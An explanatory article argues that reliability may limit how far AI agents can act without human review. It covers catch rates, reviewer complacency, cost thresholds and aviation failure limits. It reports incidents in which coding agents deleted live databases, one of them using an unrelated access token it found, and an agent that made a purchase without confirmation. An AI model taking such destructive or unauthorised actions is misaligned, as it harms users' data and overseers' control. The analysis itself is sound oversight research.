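# Why reliability may limit how far AI systems can act without supervision

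## The argument that unsupervised AI needs to be more reliable

An AI agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions with tools, such as running code, editing records or sending messages, to complete a task. How much harm its mistakes do depends partly on whether a person checks its work before it takes effect. Suppose an engineer wants to add a column to a company's customer database. The engineer can have an agent draft the command, then read and correct it before running it. If the agent runs the command itself, a mistake the engineer could have caught can damage the customer records. Some researchers argue that as companies leave agents to work unattended, reliability will replace skill as the limit on what agents can do.

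In July 2026, a developer reported that a coding agent working unsupervised had caused the loss of data from a personal project. According to *Incident 1676* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, the developer had given the agent, which ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, access to the project's live database. While repairing the database's structure, the agent ran a planning command that required the address of a disposable database, but it supplied the live database's address instead. The tool deleted all 22 tables. Most of the content was later recovered or rebuilt.

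*Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), published by Prisma, which makes the tool, explains how this can happen. Older versions replayed the history of past changes in a scratch database, which they wiped at the start of every run without asking. If the live database's address was used in place of the scratch database's, planning a change erased the real data. Madden blames tools of this kind rather than agents, because people made such mistakes before agents did, though Prisma also has a new version to promote that removes this hazard. An engineer who read the command first would at least have had a chance to notice the address.

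The chance to step in has to come before the command runs. *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (Ticong, 2026) reports a case from April 2026 in which, according to the founder of PocketOS, a coding agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, too short a time for someone watching to stop it.

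### Autonomy, accuracy and reliability

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, distinguishes autonomy from capability. Autonomy is the degree to which an agent acts without the user's involvement, and capability is how well it performs on tests. An owner can change a permission setting in a minute so that an agent does more before a person checks or approves its work, but this doesn't make the agent more capable.

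Autonomy also comes in degrees. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), a paper on software engineering with AI, describes companies extending trust in stages. An agent may at first only propose actions. Later it may act alone except at checkpoints where a person must approve consequential actions, and later still it may act freely within fixed permissions. One agent can therefore have a lot of autonomy over harmless actions and none over destructive ones. According to the paper, most companies in regulated fields use this arrangement.

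Accuracy is the average share of tasks that an agent gets right. Engineers often describe high success rates in nines. Two nines is 99%, three nines is 99.9%, and each further nine cuts failures tenfold. Over 1,000 database changes, an agent gets 100 wrong at 90% accuracy, 10 at 99%, and one at 99.9%.

Reliability is a wider notion than accuracy: how dependably an agent performs. The account that this subject most often draws on comes from a group at Princeton University, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They looked at how aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control treat the matter, and found the same four properties in each:

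- Consistency: the agent gets the same result when it repeats the same task. An airline's agent that approves a refund request on three attempts out of five, and refuses the identical request on the other two, lacks it.
- Robustness: performance holds up when conditions change, for instance when a tool fails for a moment or a customer words the request differently.
- Predictability: the agent's stated confidence is a good guide to whether it has succeeded, so that a user knows when to check.
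- Safety, in a narrow sense: when the agent does fail, the damage stays small.

Two agents with the same accuracy can differ on all of these. For example, two agents might each get 60% of tasks right. One always succeeds on the same 60 tasks in a hundred and always fails on the other 40. Once its owner has learned which tasks it fails, a person can do those 40 and the agent can do the rest alone. The other agent has a 60% chance of success on every task, so its owner can't safely hand over any of them. The difference disappears only at perfect accuracy, because an agent that always succeeds is also consistent. Rabanser and colleagues concede this to critics who consider reliability a redundant idea, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

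### Augmentation and automation

The Princeton group argues that how much this matters depends on what happens to the agent's output. In what they call augmentation, a person reviews and approves the output before it takes effect, as with a coding assistant or a search tool. In automation, the output is itself the final action, as with a customer-service chatbot or a workflow that runs overnight. They recommend that reliability requirements rise with an agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest, they write, may be "a useful assistant yet an unacceptable autonomous system".

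They use the same distinction to explain why coding assistants spread. Programmers adopted these tools despite their many mistakes because they read each suggestion before using it. A wrong suggestion caused some annoyance and wasted a little time. *New Paper*, a post for general readers by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, describes a reliability "discount" for tools whose output someone reviews.

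Surveys of programmers fit that explanation, though they cannot prove it. ITPro's *84% of software developers are now using AI* reports that in the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84% of respondents used or planned to use AI tools, up from 76% a year earlier, while nearly half did not trust the tools' accuracy. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) counts more than 49,000 respondents and finds trust falling as use rises. The two trends can be reconciled because developers used AI for drafting but did the checking and debugging themselves, according to Waters (2026), in *Stack Overflow Survey*. He also notes that the site recruited respondents mainly through its own channels, so its most active users are probably overrepresented.

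Human review protects against an AI system's mistakes, but it takes the reviewer's time. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of over 80,000 people around the world, in which the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including the burden of checking its output. Letting the system work unsupervised would remove that burden, but also the protection that review provides.

Economists use the words "automation" and "augmentation" more broadly. *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan, 2026) uses "automation" for the project of having AI replace human labour, and "augmentation" for the alternative of building AI that makes people and teams more effective. Both terms then describe directions for a whole technology. The distinction here is narrower and depends on whether someone approves a given output, which can differ between two uses of the same product.

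An agent's true autonomy can also differ from what the product's owner believes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if the person in charge approves everything without really looking, the agent has more autonomy than the company's policy states. A confirmation step can also fail in the software. Rabanser and colleagues list an incident in which OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, made a purchase without asking the user to confirm it, as it should have.

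### The steps of the argument

The worry is older than today's agents. In a 2023 interview, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, compared AI in general with the self-driving mode of his Tesla, which looked as if it could do everything and still had a long way to go in reliability. (*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* quotes the passage.) Set out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

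1. Review hides errors. A person who checks an agent's work removes some of its mistakes before they do harm, so the agent seems more dependable in use than it is.
2. Autonomy removes review. The more an agent does before anyone looks, the more of its mistakes take effect.
3. Long tasks multiply the chances to fail. An agent working alone for hours takes many steps, and any of them can go wrong.
4. Reliability improves more slowly than skill.
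5. So reliability becomes the limit on how far agents can act without supervision.

Part of this is arithmetic. Let *e* be the share of an agent's outputs that contain an error, and let *c* be the catch rate, the share of those errors that a reviewer finds and corrects in time. The residual error, meaning what remains after checking, is then

*e* × (1 − *c*).

Suppose the agent gets 10 of every 100 database changes wrong and the engineer catches eight of them. Two bad changes reach the database, so the process is 98% reliable even though the agent alone is only 90% reliable. If the engineer stops reading the changes, *c*, the share of errors caught, falls from 0.8 to zero and all ten bad changes get through. To match the earlier result without review, the agent would have to cut its error rate fivefold, from 10% to 2%. In general, it must cut its error rate by a factor of 1/(1 − *c*), using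 the value of *c* from before review stopped, so the more errors the reviewer caught, the more the agent has to improve before it can work without one.

The formula holds for any numbers, but it takes observation to learn how many errors real reviewers catch and whether software checks can make up for their absence. Autonomy, as used here, removes human review almost by definition, but automatic tests can still catch some of the same mistakes.

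The premise about long tasks is similarly mixed. If a task has *n* steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. A 100-step task then succeeds about 37% of the time at 99% per step, and about 90% of the time at 99.9% per step. The arithmetic is correct, but real steps may not be independent. *From Determinism to Delegation* calls the independence assumption optimistic because one error often causes others. An agent might also do better than the formula predicts, because it may notice and repair a mistake, or because its failures may be concentrated in a few bad runs, leaving the other runs without errors.

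The main evidence that reliability improves more slowly than skill comes from the Princeton group's own measurements, in which reliability improved only slightly over two years while accuracy rose quickly. Rabanser and colleagues expect that going from 90% to 99% reliability will be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%, and so on for each further nine. They offer this as a judgement and say it remains to be seen whether it is right.

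"Reliability" has two senses in this argument. The premises about review and long tasks concern how often an agent fails. The Princeton measurements mostly concern how it fails, meaning whether it fails consistently, which changes of wording make it fail, and how much warning it gives. The group designed its scores so that a gain in accuracy would not automatically raise them. An agent's accuracy could rise from 60% to 80%, halving its mistakes, while its consistency stayed the same.

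The conclusion also depends on something that the four premises do not state. A binding constraint is the limit that currently decides the outcome, so easing any other limit changes little. Reliability will be that constraint only if unsupervised work demands more of it than agents have and nothing else stops them sooner. In their own version of the argument, Rabanser and colleagues say that reliability will remain a barrier to deployment unless researchers and developers work on it as a goal separate from accuracy.

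The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes a scenario with a similar outcome by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In it, AI systems in 2030 quickly do tasks that take people hours, but they still make things up and cope badly with changed conditions, so people continue to review their work. The scenario assumes that AI progress as a whole stalls after 2025, whereas in the argument above, skill keeps rising and reliability lags behind it.

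### The AI Security Institute's list

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, examined what still separates current AI from systems that could automate most cognitive labour. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025) summarises the results and lists eight limitations, including insufficient reliability. Others concern tasks whose results are hard to verify, tasks that take people a long time, and learning on the job. The full report, *Understanding AI Trajectories* by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, describes the situation in September 2025 and draws on a literature review, interviews with experts inside and outside the institute, and an internal workshop.

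AISI gives three reasons for including reliability. Occasional errors, such as invented facts, make people less willing to use AI where the stakes are high. Small errors also compound over the many steps of a long task. And AI systems are often confidently wrong, which suggests that they are poor at judging how much they know. That is a handicap in real work, where people constantly have to make forecasts and take calculated risks. AISI adds that a system may state a falsehood confidently because training rewarded confident claims or because it is deliberately deceiving its user, rather than because it lacks ability.

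AISI mostly interviewed experts who believe that further scaling of today's language models will be enough to produce AI that matches people across most cognitive work, and it warns against reading the list as the full range of expert opinion. AISI expects that AI will need further advances on every limitation on the list before it can reliably automate most cognitive labour, and its summary does not single out reliability as the most important one.

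## What human review catches, and how it weakens

In human review, an agent proposes something, such as a command or a batch of new code, and a person inspects it. The reviewer finds some of the errors and either corrects them or sends the work back. The errors the reviewer misses take effect with the rest of the work.

### Catch rate and residual error

A better model lowers the error rate, *e*, but it may also lower the catch rate, *c*, because the reviewer becomes less attentive. The residual error, *e* × (1 − *c*), can then rise.

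In the earlier example, an agent gets 10 of every 100 database changes wrong, and an engineer catches eight of the errors. Suppose a new model halves the error rate to 5%. The engineer now sees mistakes less often, starts to skim, and catches only 40% of them.

| Per 100 changes | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, careful engineer | 10 | 8 | 2 |
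| New model, equally high catch rate | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| New model, relaxed engineer | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| New model, no review | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The new model makes half as many mistakes, but more bad changes reach the database because the share of mistakes that reviewers miss has tripled, from 20% to 60%. In general, if the error rate falls by a factor of *k*, fewer errors get through only if the share that reviewers miss rises by less than a factor of *k*.

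This effect stops once the agent's own error rate falls below 2%, where it can match the original result without the engineer. The problem arises between 2% and 10%, where the agent may be good enough for the engineer to relax but not good enough to work alone.

The catch rate can also fall even if the engineer stays just as careful. Suppose six of the old model's ten errors were obvious, and the engineer caught all of them, while four were subtle and the engineer caught half. If the new model stops making five of the obvious errors, the engineer catches three of the remaining five, or 60%. Two bad changes still get through, as before, because the new model avoids only errors the engineer would have caught anyway. The residual error rises to 3% only if the engineer also becomes less careful and catches just one of the four subtle errors.

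### Why reviewers miss more

Human review weakens partly because of the volume of code to check. Anthropic reports that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, has more than doubled since late 2025. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that people's capacity to review does not grow with agents' output, so the backlog grows and time pressure turns review into a formality. This position paper favours handing review to agents, but developers who want to keep reviewing describe similar pressure.

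Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in mid-2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers complained about the amount of code and how slowly they read code they had not written. Corrections added to the reading, because an agent asked to fix one fault may also change other parts of the code, so the developer has to read all of it again.

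Agents' work also tends to look right. In *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on a tool for supervising coding agents, 13 of 21 experienced users said they worried about subtle bugs that pass review, their most common concern. A reviewer of a single command may have even less information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, points out that approval prompts show a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

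Reviewers miss more errors when the material is difficult. Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, asked 385 participants to review a set of code changes and to accept or reject a proposed revision. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. Labelling the revision as AI-written or human-written made no statistically supported difference, so telling reviewers that AI wrote the code may not make them more careful.

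Human review also weakens because people pay less attention when errors are rare. Psychologists studied this in factories and aircraft long before AI agents existed.

### Complacency in older automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about industrial plants and flight decks where a computer ran the process and a person watched for trouble. She cited experiments from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. People therefore can't monitor for rare faults, so an automatic alarm has to do it. But someone has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators do not watch a system closely once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Some plants tried to force operators to pay attention by making them keep a written log, but Bainbridge wrote that people can write down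 numbers without noticing what they are.

She raised a second problem, which better attention would not solve. Engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator cannot verify its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem broadly acceptable. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. Operators also lose skills they stop using, yet they need more skill than usual when they must take over, because something has probably gone wrong.

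In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this to AI agents, arguing that supervising agents wears away the skills that supervision requires. They add that if developers train models on people's feedback, poor oversight could reinforce itself. It is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other uses of AI. But 12 of the 21 programmers in the *Hedwig* survey also feared losing their own understanding of the code.

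Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on two related failings. Complacency means checking a machine less than one should. It appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the machine for their attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice in place of one's own judgement, which leads people to overlook problems the machine did not flag and to follow wrong advice. Neither training nor instructions prevent it, and it affects teams as well as individuals.

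The half-hour limit may not apply to reviewing an agent's code, because a reviewer judges separate pieces of work, while a plant operator watches a continuous process. But a developer who runs an agent in one window while working in another has the kind of divided attention in which complacency appears.

### Catch rates for agents' actions

Few studies directly measure the catch rate, the share of wrong actions that reviewers stop, because doing so requires knowing which actions were wrong. Anthropic avoided this problem by planting the errors. It hired 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study and had them use its coding agent, Claude Code, which asked their permission before running commands. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 143 testers refused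 it, a catch rate of 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

At a catch rate of 13.6%, review would reduce a 10% error rate only to about 8.6%. There is reason to think the catch rate is higher in ordinary work. The testers had none of their own code or data at risk in the test environment, and Anthropic published the result to promote an automatic check that would replace the prompts. The decline over a session is harder to explain by low stakes, since the stakes were the same at the start. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepted the general finding and wrote that confirmation fatigue is real.

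Reviewers did much better in a smaller experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who approved an agent's actions step by step caught about 60% of those that went beyond what the agent should have done, allowing 96 of 238. The study used seven such actions, whereas Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among many harmless ones, so the difference may partly reflect how rare the bad actions were. The difference also means that no single catch rate describes how well people review agents.

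*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports from outside experiments, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not tell the user enough to make a decision. Some reports involved both problems. The reports can't show how often review catches mistakes, because people rarely report the ones they stopped in time.

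### Reviewing code that agents wrote

Programmers have another chance to catch errors when an agent submits its finished code as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that someone reviews before merging it into the project. Reviewers say they are stricter with an agent's pull requests than with a colleague's. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, asking each the same questions about pull requests by people and by AI. About 65% started with less trust in the AI's work, and 61% wanted more evidence before approving it. If doubts remained, 44% would block an AI's pull request, compared with 19% for a person's.

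Respondents also said they relied less on tests. About 55% considered reasoning through the critical cases themselves sufficient evidence for AI code, compared with 29% for human code. Such reasoning takes longer than looking at a test result. Some said they would even rewrite part of the code themselves to check difficult logic.

How people handle real pull requests only partly matches these answers. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code, which suggests that the AI-generated code took more work to check. But Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, found similar review times for both. Project maintainers accepted 83.8% of the agents' pull requests and 91.0% of the human ones, and merged most of both without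 revision. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of code repositories by Duma and colleagues in which many agent-written pull requests received no human review.

The survey recorded what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do when they are tired. It also asked about the two kinds of code side by side, which may have led respondents to exaggerate the difference. But both accounts could be accurate if reviewers read closely when they review but let much of the code through unread.

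Acceptance of a pull request is a poor guide to whether its code is correct. In the study by Watanabe and colleagues, maintainers rejected most of the failed pull requests for contextual reasons, such as another developer having already made the change. An accepted pull request can still contain a bug that nobody noticed. To find such bugs, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) identifies changes that fixed a bug, traces each bug back to the change that introduced it, and checks whether a person or an agent wrote that change.

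The study found that agents' merged code became less likely to cause bugs over time. It gives two possible explanations: reviewers may have learned where agents go wrong, or the agents may have improved. Bugs in merged code measure the residual error, *e* × (1 − *c*), which can fall because agents make fewer errors (lower *e*) or because reviewers catch a larger share of them (higher *c*). The decline therefore can't show that human review has held up.

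Bugs that people miss also seem harder for software to find. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best AI reviewer found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 64.2% of those they found only afterwards. An automatic check added to human review will therefore tend to remove fewer of the remaining errors than its overall score suggests.

### How people come to trust agents

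As people gain experience with agents, they approve fewer actions by hand. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. People who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

By the summer, many users had set up ways around the permission prompts. According to figures Anthropic published in August 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that in practice let the agent run almost anything. Users approved 97% of the prompts that did appear.

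That last number is not strong evidence of carelessness, because most commands are probably harmless. If 97% of them were, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. It is more telling that users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented before starting work. They evidently can say no when a proposal is worth reading, although they may also have more reasons to reject a plan, such as a change of mind about what they want.

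Growing trust in an agent can be justified by evidence. A developer might record how often the agent's database changes are right, stop reading the kinds that have never gone wrong, and start again if errors appear. Trust can also grow because approving has become routine and nothing terrible has happened yet. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A product that stops asking after a run of approvals could therefore be relying on approvals that the user gave out of tiredness rather than confidence in the agent.

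Reviewers can't easily separate the two from their own experience, because they see only the errors they catch, which make up a share *e* × *c* of the work. In the example above, the engineer found eight errors per 100 changes with the old model and two with the new one, so the agent seems to make a quarter as many mistakes as before, when it really makes half as many. Reading less carefully makes the agent look better, which can seem to justify reading even less carefully.

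To break this circle, a company needs information beyond the errors its reviewer catches. It can trace later failures back to the changes that caused them, ask a second person to recheck a sample of approved work, or plant a few known errors, as Anthropic did. Bainbridge considered a cruder remedy, making the automation fail more often to keep operators alert, but rejected it because operators would stop trusting the machine.

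In Anthropic's usage data, the longest unattended stretches of work in Claude Code, those in the top 0.1%, nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause, and that experienced users may have been building up trust. The data don't show whether users were learning what the agent could do or getting used to not checking, because either one, if gradual, would produce a smooth curve.

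### Intervening instead of approving

Anthropic argues that experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way. In the same data, new users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and more experienced users in about 9%, where a turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Someone who approves every action has little need to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run can watch the work as a whole and step in when it goes wrong. On this view, the important thing is that a person can intervene at the right moment.

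The research on complacency gives this argument some support, because if attention is limited and fades with repetition, it makes sense to reserve it for a few decisions that matter. Users seem to want this too. In the *Hedwig* survey, 11 of the 21 users preferred to check in at important milestones, and two more only when something risky or unexpected happened. Agents can also request a check themselves. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic could not tell whether Claude Code was stopping at the right moments.

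*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes oversight as changing form with experience rather than disappearing. It bases this on Anthropic's measurements, so it adds no independent evidence.

But not every interruption catches an error. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of cases). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user had enough to continue alone. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's default settings steer beginners towards approving each action. The rise from 5% to 9% could therefore occur without the catch rate improving.

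The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed did little of the watching that this argument requires. They rarely followed an agent's work in real time, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. Some had found that agents recovered poorly from corrections partway through a task, so one of them would stop the agent and start again. They supervised mostly before the work, by splitting it into small tasks and agreeing on a plan with the agent, and afterward, by reviewing the result.

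This could be a sensible division of effort, but they also took shortcuts. They assumed that the agent had followed the plan and that passing tests guaranteed correct code. Even careful review of a plan doesn't help if the agent departs from it. But one developer still read and approved every line of code meant for a larger system, and others let agents run freely only on prototypes.

Moving the decision earlier can also reduce protection. In the study of permission policies, some participants wrote rules in advance about what the agent could do. Among the first 94 eligible participants, these rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approving each step did. The approval prompts were tiresome and imperfect, but they let people judge actions they had not anticipated.

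Harder tasks also seem to get less supervision. When Anthropic's business customers used agents, humans had some involvement in 87% of individual actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when there was none. Anthropic notes that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

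Intervention is a better substitute for approval when a person can see a mistake and reverse it in time. Programmers can usually run code, compare versions and undo a change before release. Anthropic cautions that checking work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort. Some mistakes also happen too fast for anyone to intervene, as when the agent at PocketOS deleted a live database in nine seconds. In the post announcing automatic approval as the default, Anthropic still recommended that people review the agent's high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

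## How much reliability an unsupervised action needs

Anthropic's advice to keep reviewing high-stakes changes implies that an agent can make other changes without review. Which changes need review depends on how much harm a mistake would do, how much effort a review takes, and how many mistakes the review catches.

### The break-even rule

Let *p* be the agent's success rate on one kind of action, *L* the loss from a failure that nobody catches, *r* the cost of a review and *c* the catch rate. Without review, failures cost (1 − *p*)*L* per action on average. With review, the company pays *r* every time, and a share 1 − *c* of the failures still gets through. Dropping review is therefore cheaper when

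(1 − *p*)*L* < *r* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)*L*,

which simplifies to

1 − *p* < *r*/(*cL*).

Suppose reviewing an action costs $5 of an engineer's time and catches 80% of errors. If an uncaught error costs $50, skipping review saves money as long as the agent's error rate is below 12.5%. If an uncaught error costs $5,000, the limit is 0.125%. At $500,000 it is 0.00125%, so the agent must be about 99.999% reliable.

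The rule is a version of one that C. K. Chow published in 1957 and 1970 for machines that can decline to classify an item. *Removable Defects* (2026) describes Chow's threshold as "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant". The user only needs to know whether the success rate is above the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example where the machine should answer if it is more than 80% likely to be right, so it should answer whether the true figure is 88% or 96%.

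The same agent can need different thresholds for different errors. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a similar rule for software that reads financial documents. A wrong letter in a paragraph may do no harm, while reading 1,250.00 as 12,500.00 can lead to a payment ten times too large. Lonkar proposes separate limits for critical errors instead of a universal threshold, so that a good average can't hide them.

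A review also costs more than the reviewer's wages. Lonkar notes that reviewers sometimes change output that was correct, and *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) adds the expected damage from reviewers' mistakes to the cost of review. Reviewing one item also delays others. In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), the error risk needed to justify a review rises as reviewers' time becomes scarcer. A company with a backlog may therefore be right to review less, even though its agent has not improved.

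*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested whether AI reviewers behave in roughly this way. Their instructions counted a full check of a draft as 27 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours, so checking saved time on average when the error rate was above 4.5%. When told the true error rate, the reviewers almost always checked everything or nothing, and they switched between the two near 4.5%. People may respond less to the amount of time at stake, and they rarely know the error rate.

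### When an action is worth taking at all

A lower catch rate raises the error rate below which dropping review saves money. At the 13.6% catch rate that Anthropic measured among its testers, the limit for a $5,000 failure rises from 0.125% to about 0.74%. The agent is no safer, but the review now catches too few failures to be worth its $5 cost.

So there is a separate condition for letting the agent act. If a success is worth *V*, an unreviewed action gains *pV* and loses (1 − *p*)*L* on average. It is worth taking only if

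*p*/(1 − *p*) > *L*/*V*.

With a success worth $20, a $5 review and a catch rate of 80%, the two conditions give these limits on the error rate:

| Loss from a failure | Dropping review pays below | Acting without review beats not acting below |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 12.5% | 28.6% |
| $5,000 | 0.125% | 0.4% |
| $500,000 | 0.00125% | 0.004% |

An agent whose error rate falls between the two limits is useful, but a company gains more by reviewing its work.

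When a reviewer catches few errors, review can stop being worth its cost before the agent is reliable enough to be worth using. For example, an agent might fail 0.5% of the time, at $5,000 per failure, with a reviewer who catches 13.6% of its errors. Dropping the review saves money, but the agent still loses about $5 per action on average, so the company would do better not to use it. If the reviewer caught 80% of errors, the same agent would earn about $10 per action after paying for the review.

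### How autonomy changes the threshold

The loss from a failure depends partly on whether anyone can undo it. If a company has a good backup, a bad database change might cost $50 of an engineer's time. Without one, it might cost $5,000. The backup raises the tolerable error rate from 0.125% to 12.5%, which helps as much as cutting the agent's error rate by a factor of 100. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends requiring human checkpoints for irreversible or high-stakes actions and letting routine work continue within set limits.

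Losses also grow the longer a mistake goes unnoticed. A pricing mistake that loses $50 a day costs $50 if someone finds it on the first day and $5,000 if nobody finds it until the 100th. Removing review can lengthen this delay, because the reviewer was often the person most likely to notice. In aircraft design, the US regulator's guidance, FAA *AC 25.1309-1B*, deals with serious hidden failures partly by limiting how long they can last. One accepted method is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the time before discovery below 1 in 1,000. A part that fails once in 100,000 hours would then need a check at least every 100 hours.

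Wide permissions add rare but expensive failures that have little to do with the task, such as the deletion at PocketOS. Suppose most of an agent's failures cost $50, but one in 100 destroys something worth $500,000. The average loss per failure is then about $5,050, and the tolerable error rate falls from 12.5% to about 0.12%. Restricting the agent's access would raise the tolerable rate again without any change to the agent.

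Errors can also spread when an agent builds on earlier work that nobody reviewed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this with a share *a* of actions that go unreviewed. Let *h* be the expected harm from an unreviewed action before any spreading, and β the strength of the spreading. The average cost per action is

*r*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + β*a*).

Without spreading, the cheapest policy is to review everything or nothing. With spreading, the cheapest share of actions to leave unreviewed is (*r* − *h*)/(2β*h*) when that value is between 0 and 1, where *r* is the cost of reviewing an action, *h* is the harm per action, and β is the strength of spreading. In the paper's examples, a company should leave 78% of actions unreviewed when the harm per action is a third of the cost of review, 8% when it is four-fifths, and none when the harm exceeds the cost. The model assumes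 that reviewers catch everything, so it overstates the value of review.

Many copies of an agent can make the same mistake. If 1,000 copies each have an independent 0.1% chance of failing on a given day, about one will fail that day. If they instead share a flaw that has a 0.1% chance of appearing on a given day, none fails on most days, but about one day in 1,000 they all do. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes a badly calibrated vision system on a production line that passes a whole defective run before anyone notices, which leads to thousands of identical claims instead of one.

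### Losses that do not average out

The break-even rule gives the same result for both cases of 1,000 copies because their average number of failures is the same, even though a company may not survive the second case.

Suppose a single failure would cost a company $1 million, which is everything it has. If a review costs $5 and catches 80% of errors, the break-even error rate is 1 in 160,000. A company whose agent takes 500 such actions a day would reach 160,000 actions in 320 days. If the agent's error rate is exactly at break-even and the company stops reviewing its actions, the company has about a 63% chance of going bankrupt by then. The savings on review balance the losses only on average over many companies, and a company that goes bankrupt gets no further savings.

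Even if the company keeps the review and it catches four in five errors, the chance of bankruptcy over the same period is still about 18%. The company needs to make the failure impossible or much less damaging, for instance by denying the agent access to whatever could ruin it.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with the other scores would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%. They instead treat safety as a hard constraint that allows no worsening.

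### What safety engineers require

Engineers who build equipment that can kill people set limits on failure according to its consequences. The FAA's guidance gives these limits for aircraft systems, as average rates for each kind of failure:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest allowed rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
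| Major | Distress and possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

Each step up in severity cuts the allowed rate by a factor of 100. The break-even rule would give the same pattern if each step made the loss 100 times greater.

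The limit for catastrophic failures began as a rough estimate. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed around a tenth of them to aircraft systems. That gave a target of one per 10 million hours for all systems together. They later assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the target equally among them. The well-known limit of one per billion hours therefore applies to each kind of failure, not to the whole aircraft.

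The FAA requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however low the failure's calculated probability. It treats any group of failures as a single failure if engineers can't show they are independent, so failures in 1,000 copies of an agent with a shared flaw would count as one.

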